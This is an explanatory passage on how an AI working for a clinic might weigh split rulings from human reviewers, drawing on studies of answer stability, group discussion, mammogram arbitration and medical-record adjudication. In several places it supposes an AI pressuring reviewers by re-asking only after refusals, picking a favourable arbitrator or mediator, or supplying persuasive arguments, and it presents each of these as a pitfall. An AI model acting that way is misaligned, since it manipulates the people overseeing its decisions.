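In one of the contested kidney choices, 63% of all answers favoured patient A and 37% patient B. Litvinova and colleagues describe a model that could produce this split even if all the judges were alike. Each judge draws a few pieces of evidence from the same mixed pool and follows the majority of them. The judges disagree only because they happened to draw different evidence, so each would disagree with her own earlier answer as often as with another judge's.

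If everyone answered the kidney question at random in a 63–37 ratio, average stability over 20 repeats would be about 64%. The observed average was 86%, so people differed from each other in lasting ways.

But this doesn't mean that 86% of the disagreement is permanent. A better test is to compare two answers from one person with two answers from different people. If a person's stability is s, two of their answers differ with probability 2s(1 − s). With an average stability of m and a variance of v across people, the average probability is

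2(m − m² − v).

For the 63–37 choice, m is 0.858 and v is about 0.020, so two answers from the same person differ about 20% of the time. Two answers from different people differ 47% of the time (2 × 0.632 × 0.368). Random variation within each person would therefore produce about 44% of the disagreement, and lasting differences between people the other 56%. The calculation gives similar results for the other two contested choices.

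| Division of answers | Average stability | Different people's answers differ | Same person's answers differ | Share of disagreement that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63–37 | 85.8% | 47% | 20% | 56% |
| 53–47 | 86.4% | 50% | 19% | 61% |
| 72–28 | 87.9% | 40% | 17% | 58% |

The averages hide large differences between people. On the 63–37 choice, 20 people gave the same answer every time, while four were between 50% and 60% stable, which is close to random.

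Some of the variation in a person's answers may be a real change in how that person decides. To look for this, Boerstler and colleagues trained a predictive model on each session's answers. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of possible choices, and models of different people agreed on 73.4%. This small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers, because the models of the same person were trained on one session each, while the models of different people were trained on all of a person's sessions. Even for an artificial judge that followed one fixed rule, models from different sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time.

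Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of real change. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models of a person's answers agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Purely random answers wouldn't produce that pattern. Many of the people with the most stable answers also relied on fewer features as the sessions went on.

Another 55 people often changed their answers but seemed to keep the same way of deciding, which looks more like noise. The largest group, 153 people, had unstable answers and unstable models. It's hard to tell whether their values changed, because a model trained on erratic answers will change from session to session even if the person's values don't.

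### Asking the clinic's panel again

If each of the three reviewers of the father's file independently has a 15% chance of switching, a second round after a 2–1 vote for release would turn out as follows.

| Second round | Probability |
|---|---|
| The same three answers | 61% |
| 2–1 for release, with a different dissenter | 4% |
| Unanimous for release | 11% |
| A majority against release | 24% |

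When two of three people vote for release, asking them again is more than twice as likely to reverse the majority as to make it unanimous, because either of two people can leave the majority but only one can join it. If the majority does reverse, the AI has no particular reason to trust the new majority more than the first.

The result also depends on who is undecided. Suppose two reviewers never switch and the third answers at random. If the third reviewer was the dissenter, the second vote is unanimous half the time. If she was one of the two who approved, the majority reverses half the time.

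Asking the same people again can still provide evidence if the question has a right answer. In the earlier clinic calculation, a fourth reviewer who was right 80% of the time was worth 4.4 points. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a settled view that is right 87.5% of the time, but gives the answer opposite to that view 10% of the time. A single answer is still right 80% of the time, and two answers from the same reviewer differ 18% of the time, which is close to the kidney results.

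One approval then multiplies the odds that release is right by 4. Two approvals from the same reviewer multiply them by about 6.5, compared with 16 for approvals from two independent reviewers. Asking all three reviewers again is worth about 3.4 points, less than asking one new person. No matter how many times the AI asked, it would learn only the reviewers' settled views, each of which is wrong one time in eight.

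In this model, if all three reviewers repeat their answers, the probability that release is right still rises from 0.80 to 0.87, because a stray answer is less likely to have created the majority. That is just enough to justify release with the original payoffs. But the model assumes that the reviewers consider the case afresh. If they just repeat what they remember saying an hour ago, the AI learns nothing. If they disagree about values, the AI learns only how settled each of them is.

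### When being asked again is a hint

The kidney researchers tried to keep people from noticing the repeats, but the clinic's reviewers would know the AI was asking again and might conclude that their first answer was unwelcome.

*Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow‐Up Questions* (Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of asking again on four- and five-year-olds. Each child guessed which of two cups held a sticker, and the experimenter then asked in a neutral tone whether that was the child's final guess. Fourteen of 22 children switched when the experimenter had looked inside the cups, compared with 7 of 22 when she hadn't. A second experiment gave a similar result, with 12 of 18 children switching in one group and 6 of 18 in the other.

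Switching answers when asked again can be sensible. If an adult readily confirms right answers but avoids calling an answer wrong, a repeated question suggests a mistake. Bonawitz and colleagues found this pattern in recordings of mothers talking with young children. Mothers asked again after 8% of right answers and 35% of wrong ones, so a repeat more than quadrupled the odds that the child was wrong.

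Adults are probably less sensitive to this. Bonawitz and colleagues cite earlier research in which four-year-olds changed their answers to repeated questions more often than adults did. The research on adults here mostly concerns open criticism, which is a stronger signal than a repeated question. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* describes a standard test in which people answer 20 questions about a story, are told they made mistakes however well they did, and then answer the questions again. Szpitalak and Polczyk (2020), in *Reducing interrogative suggestibility*, found that people changed fewer answers after such criticism if they had also been praised for their memory.

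Even a neutral question could feel like criticism if the AI repeats it only after refusals, because reviewers will learn that a repeat means the AI was looking for an approval. Asking only the dissenter has a similar effect. The pressure would be greatest if the AI kept asking until it got an approval. The AI should ask all three reviewers again, as it would when checking for slips, and explain that it does this whenever rulings differ. In another study that Bonawitz and colleagues cite, young children switched answers less when they were given a reason for the repeated questions.

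### Which of two answers should count?

Second answers aren't reliably better than first ones. If the third reviewer refuses on Monday and approves on Thursday, the AI shouldn't use the later answer just because she may have thought about it more.

Vul and Pashler asked people to estimate figures such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, then to make a second, different guess. When the second guess came immediately, the average squared error was 555 for first guesses, 638 for second guesses and 508 for the average of the two. When it came three weeks later, averaging helped more, with errors of 542, 610 and 447 respectively. *Measuring the crowd within again* (Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues, 2014) repeated the experiment and confirmed that averaging helps in both cases.

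In the spine X-ray data, however, the typical expert was right 86% of the time in the first session and 91% in the second.

The AI can't average a yes and a no, but it could ask the reviewer how confident she was each time. Litvinova and colleagues recommend using the more confident of an expert's two conflicting answers if nothing better is available. In both of their datasets, this was more accurate than choosing at random or always using the first answer. It was more accurate than always using the second answer only for the mammograms. In theory, the rule should backfire on cases that mislead most experts, because they'll tend to be confident and wrong, although the data didn't clearly show this. None of the women in the repeated mammogram cases had cancer, so those results show only that the rule reduced false alarms.

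If the AI has no information about confidence, it should treat one yes and one no from the same reviewer as cancelling out.

If a reviewer's rulings express her values, the reason she changed her answers matters. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should then follow her earlier preference, her later one, or neither. A reviewer who starts to ignore most of a patient's features may have worked out what matters to her, which favours the later answers, or may just be tired, which favours the earlier ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI can't tell which from her choices alone, so it should ask for her reasons.

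A reviewer who switches may also have thought all along that the case is very close. Boerstler and colleagues suggest that some people who switch are indifferent between the two patients, but they point out that the patients themselves are not indifferent to the outcome. The AI could let the clinic's reviewers answer "too close to call" so that it doesn't mistake an arbitrary choice for a firm judgment.

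When the AI needs permission, the latest valid decision normally counts. If the clinic's director approves the release but withdraws her approval before the AI sends the file, the AI no longer has permission, even if she sounded more confident the first time. If she refuses and later approves, the AI should confirm that she means to authorize the release and isn't just giving a new opinion about it.

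### When a repeat is useful

Asking the same people again is most useful for catching slips. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners pairs of fingerprints that they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the pairs before. The examiners repeated about 90% of their decisions that two prints did or didn't match, but none of the four false matches and only 30% of the wrongly rejected matches.

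That still doesn't make a changed answer trustworthy. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers are mistakes, and a second round changes 70% of the mistakes and 10% of the sound answers. It would change 35 mistakes and 95 sound answers, so an AI that always used the second answer would lose more than it gained. A change should prompt the AI to find out why the answer changed. Most of the fingerprint examiners who changed a decision moved to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite answer, which is another reason to give reviewers that option.

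Asking people to confirm a choice immediately takes little effort, but it may catch few mistakes. In the larger kidney study, people saw a message showing which patient they were about to choose and could go back. They went back less than 2% of the time, even on contested choices. The clinic's AI could show a similar message when a reviewer first rules ("You are about to refuse the release"), so the reviewer could correct a wrong click without a second round.

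Asking a reviewer again makes more sense if she was unsure the first time. Litvinova and colleagues see little benefit in asking confident experts again, because they are unlikely to change their answers. If the AI can wait a few days before asking again, the reviewer is also less likely to repeat her first answer from memory.

If the AI can reach other qualified reviewers, it should usually ask them rather than ask the same people again. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise* (Fiechter and Kornell, 2021), people estimated how many asterisks they had just seen on a screen. Without practice, averaging one person's repeated estimates improved accuracy, and averaging different people's estimates improved it more. After practice with feedback, each person gave nearly the same estimate every time, so asking that person again no longer helped, but asking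 other people still did.

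## Do discussion and added context settle disagreements?

When the AI only repeats its question, the reviewers have nothing new to consider. It can add context, such as the daughter's reason for wanting her father's file, or have the reviewers exchange reasons, so that the two who approved find out why the third refused. Context mainly helps reviewers who are unsure what they are judging. Discussion helps when someone has overlooked a detail or misread a rule, but it often fails when people see the case as a matter of opinion. Discussion can also produce agreement without making the answer any more likely to be right.

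### Which disagreements survive a discussion

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) tested whether discussion resolved disagreements among paid online workers on two tasks. In one, workers decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic, with no formal definition to settle the question. In the other, they followed written guidelines to decide whether a sentence stated a particular relation between a person and a place, such as that the person had lived there.

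Each worker first answered alone. Software then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. The members argued by text chat under invented names, in two rounds an hour apart, and then each answered again without seeing the others' new answers. They could choose either label or "irresolvable", which made it easier to admit that the group was stuck. But the researchers offered a bonus for each case on which the whole group chose the correct answer, which may have encouraged people to agree.

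The analysis covers 308 groups. All three members took part in 206 of them, and the other 102 had shrunk to two people who disagreed. A case counted as resolved only if everyone in the group ended with the same label, and that label wasn't "irresolvable". The table shows what predicted whether a group would resolve its case, and its last column converts each coefficient into a multiplier for the odds.

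| What differed between groups | Coefficient | Odds of resolution multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Members called the case subjective | −2.16 | 0.12 |
| Members blamed contradictory evidence in the text | −1.48 | 0.23 |
| Members blamed a fuzzy definition | −1.45 | 0.23 |
| Members wrote equal amounts | −1.49 | 0.23 |
| The group started 2–1 instead of 1–1 | −0.67 | 0.51 |
| The task was sarcasm (not statistically significant) | 0.61 | 1.84 |

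Each of the first three rows compares a group in which every member gave that row's explanation with a group in which nobody did. A group that would otherwise have an even chance of agreeing has about a 10% chance when all its members call the case subjective. But members gave these explanations after the discussion, and some may have decided that a case was subjective because they had just failed to agree about it. The coefficients therefore probably overstate how well an AI could predict failure in advance.

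Groups were more likely to agree if one member wrote much more than another, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that discussion of an easy case ends when one person points out a detail and the others accept it, while a hard case keeps everyone writing. If so, silencing a reviewer wouldn't help the clinic's panel agree.

Groups of two agreed more often, perhaps because they had only one person to persuade, so the clinic's AI shouldn't drop a reviewer to make agreement easier. It also shouldn't expect the majority to persuade the dissenter. About half of the groups that started 2–1 ended with everyone agreeing with the original majority, while the rest stayed divided or adopted the dissenter's answer. Schaekermann and colleagues see this as evidence that their method discouraged people from blindly following the majority. But they combined the last two outcomes, so the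 result doesn't show how often a dissenter persuaded the others.

Workers said discussions succeeded when someone clarified the instructions, pointed to words that others had missed, or exposed an assumption. They said the written definitions in the relation task helped them agree, and they saw the lack of instructions in the sarcasm task as an obstacle. One worker explained a failed discussion by writing, "I think it depends on how people view sarcasm." At the clinic, a discussion could quickly correct a reviewer who thinks the policy covers only living patients, but it is less likely to persuade one who has read the policy and thinks a dead man's privacy matters more than his daughter's wishes.

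### Unsure reviewers and opposed reviewers

A yes or no doesn't show whether a reviewer was certain or torn. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, measured this by asking each person for the range of ratings they found acceptable instead of a single rating. A wide range means the person is unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity, and ranges that lie far apart mean that people disagree.

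The ambiguity of a case is the average width of its ranges. Disagreement is harder to measure, because wide ranges overlap more by chance. On a scale from 0 to 1, Chen and Zhang therefore calculate reviewer i's agreement with the others as

Σ_j [overlap(i, j) − w_j],

where overlap(i, j) is the share of i's range that lies inside j's range, and w_j is the width of j's range, which is roughly the overlap that chance would produce. The disagreement score is the average of these values across reviewers, with the sign reversed.

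Suppose two of the clinic's reviewers rate how acceptable it is to release the file, and both give a range of 0.2 to 0.8. Ambiguity is high, at 0.6, and disagreement is low, at −0.4. If one instead answers 0.1 to 0.2 and the other 0.8 to 0.9, ambiguity is only 0.1 and disagreement rises to 0.1. If asked a yes-or-no question, the first pair could easily have given opposite answers, and the AI would have mistaken their shared doubt for a conflict.

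Chen and Zhang tested added context as a remedy for ambiguity, and guidelines written through discussion as a remedy for disagreement. Online workers rated how similar 50 pairs of words were and how toxic 50 Wikipedia comments were. The added context was a sentence using each word, or the preceding comment. A separate group discussed the disputed items and wrote new guidelines, such as that statements about policies rather than people aren't toxic. New raters then used these guidelines without any discussion of their own.

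In the most ambiguous tenth of cases, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. In the most disputed tenth, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. Each percentage comes from only five items, a tenth of 50. Extreme scores also tend to be less extreme when measured again, even if nothing changes. This tendency probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since context didn't significantly reduce disagreement and the guidelines didn't significantly reduce ambiguity.

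A remedy for one problem can also make the other worse. On the most disputed word pairs, the guidelines significantly increased ambiguity, perhaps because they made raters think of more ways two words could be similar. When Chen and Zhang gave context for every item, average disagreement rose by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. Neither rise met their threshold for statistical significance, so both may be due to chance. Still, context could plausibly increase disagreement about comments, because once people understand what a comment means, they can disagree about whether it is toxic. The clinic's reviewers might similarly disagree more if they learned that the daughter was writing a memoir.

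Chen and Zhang used their data to simulate a system that chose a remedy for each item. It gave context to the most ambiguous tenth of items, and guidelines to those in the most disputed tenth that hadn't already received context. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, but not significantly. The simulation left at least 80% of the items unchanged, so even a useful method might have had little effect on the average. The evidence for matching the remedy to the problem is therefore promising but limited.

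It does suggest what the clinic's AI should do first. If the reviewers give wide ranges, the AI should look for more facts before it arranges a discussion, because reviewers who are unsure what they're judging have little to discuss. If their ranges are narrow and far apart, the AI should have them explain their reasons to each other.

### Compromise on moral questions

Unlike those two studies, *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) tested discussion of moral choices, at public events in Buenos Aires and Vancouver. The main analysis covers 1,096 groups of three in Buenos Aires and 194 in Vancouver. In Buenos Aires, people judged four stories, including one about an abortion in the twentieth week and one about parents who smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the whole family.

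Each person rated how acceptable the action was from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. The groups then had up to two minutes to discuss each story and agree on one rating, or write an X if they couldn't. The sample sizes in the Buenos Aires tests imply that about 73% of the discussions ended in agreement.

That is a high rate for two minutes of talk about abortion, but the scale made agreement easier because people who start at 0, 5 and 10 can all accept a 5. Reviewers who must choose between releasing and withholding a file have no such midpoint. If someone with the authority allowed it, the clinic's AI could offer them a compromise, such as sending only the page on hereditary diseases. A compromise that everyone accepts may still be wrong or unlawful.

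Groups were more likely to agree if their ratings started close together, if the people at the extremes were unsure, and if the person in the middle was confident. Navajas and colleagues call confident people in the middle "confident grays". The middle person's rating also had the most influence on the group's answer. Confidence in a moderate view was fairly common, since 29% of the people who gave a 5 rated their confidence at 8 or more.

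Groups with evenly spaced ratings, such as 0, 5 and 10, agreed more often than lopsided groups with the same range, such as 0, 9 and 10. Navajas and colleagues conclude that groups agree through mediation more than through pressure from a majority. But the data don't show that adding a confident moderate causes agreement, because the researchers didn't assign people to groups by their confidence. Some of the effect of even spacing may also be statistical, because when the researchers combined the answers of people who had rated the stories twice without talking to anyone, evenly spaced groups still moved closer together slightly more than lopsided ones.

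If the clinic can add a reviewer to a discussion, someone who understands both sides may help more than another supporter of the majority. The AI would need to know the reviewer's view beforehand, and shouldn't then treat their ruling as a random sample of opinion. Choosing a mediator who favours the outcome the AI expects would also bias the result.

Average ratings became more extreme in 41.1% of the debates and less extreme in 42.5%, although the moves towards the middle were larger. Confidence rose by 0.52 points among people whose groups had agreed, and by 0.21 points even among those whose groups had not. The AI therefore shouldn't treat a reviewer's greater confidence after a discussion as a sign that she is right.

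### Agreement that ends with the meeting

A reviewer can accept a group's decision without changing her own view. *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2021) compared individuals' judgments of moral dilemmas with judgments that groups reached by consensus. The groups were more utilitarian, meaning more willing to cause harm or break a moral rule for a better overall outcome. But the discussion did not change people's individual judgments, according to the paper's highlights, as reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021).

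Groups also felt less stress than individuals after answering, so the clinic's reviewers might release the file together even if each would have hesitated to do it alone.

The preprint *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a similar pattern in an experiment where 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organization. They decided alone, then in groups after a discussion, then alone again. Discussion moved the groups towards fairer divisions, whether they had to agree unanimously or used the median proposal. Selfish people in mixed groups changed the most. The effect disappeared when people decided alone again.

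In the Buenos Aires experiment, however, some changes lasted at least until people rated again on their own a few minutes later. Among people who had started with an extreme rating, 45.5% changed it after the discussion, compared with 12.8% in a smaller study without discussion. So a discussion can change private opinions, but the AI can't tell from a joint answer that it did.

After the discussion, the AI should ask each reviewer to rule privately. If the private rulings still split 2–1, the group's agreement is not evidence that the dissenter has changed her mind. It may still count as permission, since colleagues often agree to abide by a decision they would not have made alone, and the clinic may have given the panel authority to decide jointly. If so, the AI should record that the panel authorized the release, not that three people independently judged it right.

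### Agreement and correctness

Even a sincere agreement can be wrong, and a different panel might sincerely agree on the opposite. Grant review offers some evidence, because several experts often score the same proposal and then discuss it. The review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* reports that several studies found very low agreement between single reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and 0.23 for medical research, though another study found 0.80.

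*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* summarizes earlier research which found that panel discussions reduce disagreement among the reviewers but don't make the final score more reliable overall. Reliability means roughly how closely another set of reviewers would reproduce the score. In the European grants that the paper analysed, experts already agreed closely before they met, so discussion had little disagreement to remove.

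Agreement within a panel can rise without any gain in reliability. Suppose any two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.2. The average score of three independent reviewers then has a correlation of about 0.43 with the average of another three. If each panel meets and all its members adopt the panel's average, agreement within each panel becomes perfect, but the correlation between the two panels is still 0.43. If they instead adopt the score of whoever speaks first, the correlation between the panels falls to 0.2.

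A funder could also get more agreement by choosing reviewers who are alike. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, a study of 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) found less disagreement between reviewers of the same gender, although most of the study's effects were small. This doesn't show that single-gender panels give more accurate scores.

If the clinic's AI ignores this distinction, it can release a file when it shouldn't. In the earlier calculation, release was 80% likely to be right after the 2–1 vote. Suppose the third reviewer then switches her vote because she dislikes conflict. If the AI counts the result as three independent approvals, it will calculate a 98% probability and release the file. But if she would have switched whether or not release was right, the discussion added no evidence, and the probability is still 80%, below the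 83% needed for release.

With these numbers, discussion can justify release only if the panel is at least 1.25 times as likely to agree to release when release is right as when it is wrong. Suppose the panel would unanimously approve 60% of the time if release is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. Unanimous approval then raises the probability that release is right to 0.89, and the discussion is worth 0.8 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.8 points. An independent ruling from a fourth reviewer was worth 4.4 points and would take only one person's time. The 60% and 30% are invented, and a good discussion could do better.

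### When arguments improve accuracy

The best reply to this scepticism comes from tasks in which people can check an argument. In *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016), online workers decided whether a sentence implied that someone had lived in a place. Holding national office counted as evidence of this, but working in a place didn't. One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state", and a worker pointed out that only a president would have a secretary of state, so under the rules Bush must have lived in the United States.

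Workers who only gave an answer were right 59% of the time. Others also had to write down their reasons and then read an argument for the opposite answer. They were right 66% of the time before reading the argument and 71% afterward, so more than half of the gain over the first group may have come from explaining their own answers. The researchers can't rule out that the extra work drove away less careful workers.

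The full system sent workers an opposing argument only when one was available, and kept only workers who wrote fairly complex explanations. It reached 84% accuracy. For the same money, a majority vote reached 58%, and a statistical method that gave more weight to reliable workers reached 64%. More votes didn't help much because most workers got these sentences wrong, and the result hardly changed after three or four answers. An argument can help because it lets a correct minority persuade other workers.

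The case for letting the clinic's reviewers talk is strongest when only the dissenter has noticed a clause that forbids the release. Polling ten more people who haven't read the clause could give the AI ten more wrong approvals. If the dissenter quotes it, her colleagues can check it.

Bad arguments also change people's minds. In an early version of MicroTalk, almost as many people abandoned a correct answer because of a bad argument as corrected a wrong one because of a good argument. Arguments written by the researchers changed workers' answers 46% of the time, compared with 20% for arguments by other workers, but the share of changes that were corrections didn't differ detectably between the two. Final accuracy was 80% with the researchers' arguments and 71% with the workers', a difference that could be due to chance. Because an argument can be persuasive without being sound, an AI that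 can write very persuasively should be careful about supplying the arguments itself.

The researchers also chose 20 of the hardest sentences for the test, and the correct answer to every one was "true", so anything that made workers more inclined to answer "true" would have looked like better reasoning.

Schaekermann and colleagues also measured accuracy on 25 sentences with known answers. These came from the dataset used for MicroTalk, so the test may share this weakness. They compared discussion with two simpler procedures. In one, 24 people reconsidered their answers alone. In the other, 26 people also saw how their group had split but couldn't talk about it. Only discussion improved accuracy significantly, and it did better than either alternative. With such small comparison groups, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the simpler procedures. The researchers also left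 out answers that people changed to "irresolvable", which would overstate the benefit of discussion if it led people to give up on the hardest sentences.

When groups resolved a case, their answer was more likely to be correct if members had blamed missing context for their dispute, and less likely if they thought the case needed an expert. These estimates are very imprecise, so the first effect could multiply the odds of a correct answer by anything from about 1.1 to 300. Still, if the clinic's reviewers agree on a legal question but admit they don't understand the law, the AI should not rely on their agreement.

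Nobody could run the same comparison for sarcasm or for the value of a dead man's privacy, because neither has an answer key. Results from tasks with checkable answers support using discussion to correct errors about the file, the caller or the policy, but they don't show that discussion leads people to better values.

### Running a discussion at the clinic

Sometimes reviewers need a clearer rule rather than a discussion. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, showed professors a short training video about a grant-scoring scale. Without any discussion, those who watched it agreed more with each other and matched the scale's definitions more accurately than those who didn't. Training didn't get the three psychiatrists to agree on chatbot replies, but it is an easy first step when reviewers are misreading a scale or a policy.

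If the AI arranges a discussion, the reviewers should write their rulings and reasons before they see anyone else's. This keeps their three answers independent, and the MicroTalk results suggest that writing reasons may itself improve accuracy. Showing people arguments for both sides before they answered did not help in early MicroTalk tests.

The AI can then share the reviewers' reasons without names. This resembles the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several anonymous rounds and a facilitator summarizes the arguments. The facilitator's summaries can influence the outcome, so the clinic's AI should forward each reviewer's own words. It can correct a factual error, such as a wrong date of death, but it should send the correction to every reviewer.

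The AI shouldn't require the panel to agree. Research by Nemeth, which Schaekermann and colleagues cite, found that jurors who had to reach a unanimous verdict argued more, changed their assessments more often and felt more confident in the result. After the exchange, each reviewer should rule again in private, with "we can't settle this" as an option. If a reviewer changes her ruling, the AI should ask why. If she says she hadn't seen the consent form, the AI can check that document. If she says she didn't want to hold everyone up, the AI has a reason to keep counting her original refusal.

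For a decision as serious as releasing psychiatric records, the clinic could give the same documents to a second panel that knows nothing about the first panel's discussion. If both panels agree to release the file, that is better evidence than one panel's agreement, although an error in the documents could still mislead them both. If the panels disagree with each other, the first panel's agreement depended partly on who took part.

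## Who should decide when the reviewers cannot agree?

If the clinic's reviewers are still divided after checking the facts and exchanging reasons, the AI can escalate the father's file to an expert who knows more than they do, a person with the authority to decide, or the body that writes the clinic's rules. Each gives a different kind of answer, so the AI should choose based on why the reviewers disagree.

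### Three recipients

An expert helps when the reviewers lack knowledge. The clinic's lawyer may know of a statute on dead patients' records, and a geneticist may know whether the father's illness is hereditary. After the 2–1 vote, a ruling from an expert who is right 95% of the time is worth 7.1 points, compared with 4.4 for a fourth reviewer. The gain comes from the expert's greater reliability on this particular question, so a senior surgeon who is no better than the reviewers at questions of privacy is worth no more than a fourth reviewer.

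A person with authority settles what the clinic may do. Suppose the clinic's director approves the release but knows no more about privacy than the reviewers, and would have approved it whether or not it was right. The AI now has permission, but the probability that release is right is still 0.80. The director has overruled the dissenting reviewer, but no one has shown that she was wrong. Robert Jackson, a US Supreme Court justice, made a similar point in 1953 when he wrote that the court's judges were "infallible only because we are final".

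The director's wording also affects who decides. If she says "You may release it," the choice stays with the AI, which should still withhold the file on the original payoffs. She makes the choice herself if she says "Release it," so she should hear about the dissent and the risk before she answers.

Third, the AI can ask whoever writes the rule, such as a committee that sets the clinic's records policy. The committee can settle the question for every later request, but it may meet only once a month. If the surgeon needs an answer by Friday, the AI should ask the director about this file and the committee about future ones.

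| Why the reviewers disagree | Who should get the case | What the answer settles |
|---|---|---|
| A fact is missing | Whoever can find it out, whatever their rank | The fact |
| They lack expertise | An expert on that question | What is probably right, as far as the expert is reliable |
| A rule has two readings | The lawyer, then the rule's author if the rule is unsettled | How the clinic should read the rule |
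| They hold different values | The director for this file, the committee for later ones | What the clinic will do, but not who was right |

### Arbitration in breast screening

Breast screening provides large-scale evidence about arbitration, because cancers that appear later reveal some of the mistakes. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, the European standard is for two readers to examine each mammogram and a third to arbitrate if they disagree about recalling the woman for more tests. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) analysed a trial at 46 English centres, of which 13 used a third reader and 33 used a group instead. The two readers disagreed about roughly 3.5% of 1.1 million women.

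*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) covers 487,118 women in Norway, where the two radiologists discuss the case and consult a third only if they can't agree. The two initially disagreed about 7.4% of the women. This is higher than the English figure at least partly because a "probably benign" from one radiologist and a "normal" from the other counted as a disagreement.

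Few of the disputed mammograms led to a cancer diagnosis, but in 697 of the 3,024 cancers that screening found (23%), one of the two radiologists had scored the mammogram as normal. A programme that sent home every woman with a disputed mammogram would have missed those 697 cancers. Recalling all of these women would have added about 27,000 recalls to the 19,780 that took place.

Arbitration reduces false alarms but misses some cancers. In the Norwegian data, 117 of the 30,242 women whom the radiologists discussed and sent home had a cancer diagnosis within two years, before their next screening. Their odds of such a diagnosis were 2.4 times those of women whom both radiologists had initially cleared. In the English audit *Does arbitration work?*, Williams, Deane and colleagues (2021) followed 829 women whom arbitrators had returned to routine screening. At the next round, 11 had cancer in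 the same breast. Not all of these cases were necessarily mistakes, since some tumours may have been invisible or absent the first time.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off more directly in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. They had pairs of experienced readers arbitrate old cases with at least three years of follow-up from two London centres. Compared with recalling everyone either original reader had flagged, arbitration avoided recalling about 2,300 women without cancer, but it also failed to recall 56 women who had cancer or later developed it. In 26 of the 56, the original screening had found the cancer, so the second set of arbitrators reversed a correct decision. One of the centres also arbitrated cases that both readers had flagged, so not all 26 began as split verdicts.

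Arbitrators also disagree with each other. Wharton, Taylor and Cooke (2013), in *Arbitration of round masses*, gave the same 36 mammograms to six pairs of arbitrators who usually worked together. One pair recalled 39% of the women and another recalled 81%. All six pairs agreed on only a third of the cases. The sample was small and covered one difficult type of case, but the results show why the AI shouldn't choose its own adjudicator. An AI that knew each pair's habits could double the chance of a recall by choosing whom to ask, so the clinic should decide in advance who arbitrates which cases.

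Better reviewers might make some escalations unnecessary. Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas (2024), in *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting*, compared two periods at a Scottish centre. Experienced readers disagreed on 36 of 4,654 mammograms, and a less experienced team disagreed on 92 of 3,738. The periods were several years apart, so experience may not explain the whole difference.

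### Adjudicating disagreements about medical records

Most disagreements may not need a senior decision. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026), four oncologists answered 500 questions from the records of 100 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Some questions needed one document, such as whether a patient was currently taking a drug. Others required combining years of reports and test results, such as whether a patient was eligible for a treatment. Two of the four oncologists answered each question independently, and they agreed on 326 of the 500.

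A senior haematologist adjudicated the rest, except for 29 that both oncologists had declined to answer. The haematologist had the same records as the oncologists and saw their answers side by side, with the evidence and comments attached. The haematologist could adopt either answer, give a different one, or abstain. If only one oncologist had answered, the haematologist checked that answer instead of accepting it by default. The haematologist abstained on two cases, which left 143 with a final answer.

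| What the adjudicator found | Cases | Share of 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers meant the same thing | 56 | 39.2% |
| One doctor had made an error that would not change treatment | 52 | 36.4% |
| The answers had different consequences for treatment | 12 | 8.4% |
| The question or the evidence was ambiguous | 10 | 7.0% |
| Only one doctor had answered | 8 | 5.6% |
| Both were correct, at different levels of detail | 5 | 3.5% |

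Both oncologists were right in 61 of the 143 cases. The clinic's AI could catch some splits like these by checking whether the reviewers' answers would lead to different actions. For example, "Release it" and "Release it once she shows identification" lead to the same action if the daughter has already shown her passport. The AI would find it harder to tell in advance that a disagreement is unimportant. The haematologist identified the 52 harmless errors only after reviewing the records.

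Moll and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this procedure. The haematologist who made every final decision had also drafted the questions, and there was no independent second review. When an AI system later answered the same questions, its answers differed from the reference answers in 115 cases. The same haematologist judged that the AI was right and the reference wrong in 11 of these, and that both answers were defensible in another 39. The reference probably contains more than 11 errors, because nobody looked for errors in the answers that the AI had matched.

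The study also gives a reason not to let the AI break the tie. The AI made errors on 12.2% of the questions, while the oncologists had disagreements involving an error or a different clinical conclusion on 13.6%. But 58% of the AI's errors were clinically significant, compared with 19% of those disagreements. The comparison isn't quite even, since the researchers measured the doctors before adjudication and the AI against the final answers. The AI used a fairly small model that could run inside the hospital, and a stronger one might make fewer serious errors.

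### How courts pass a question on

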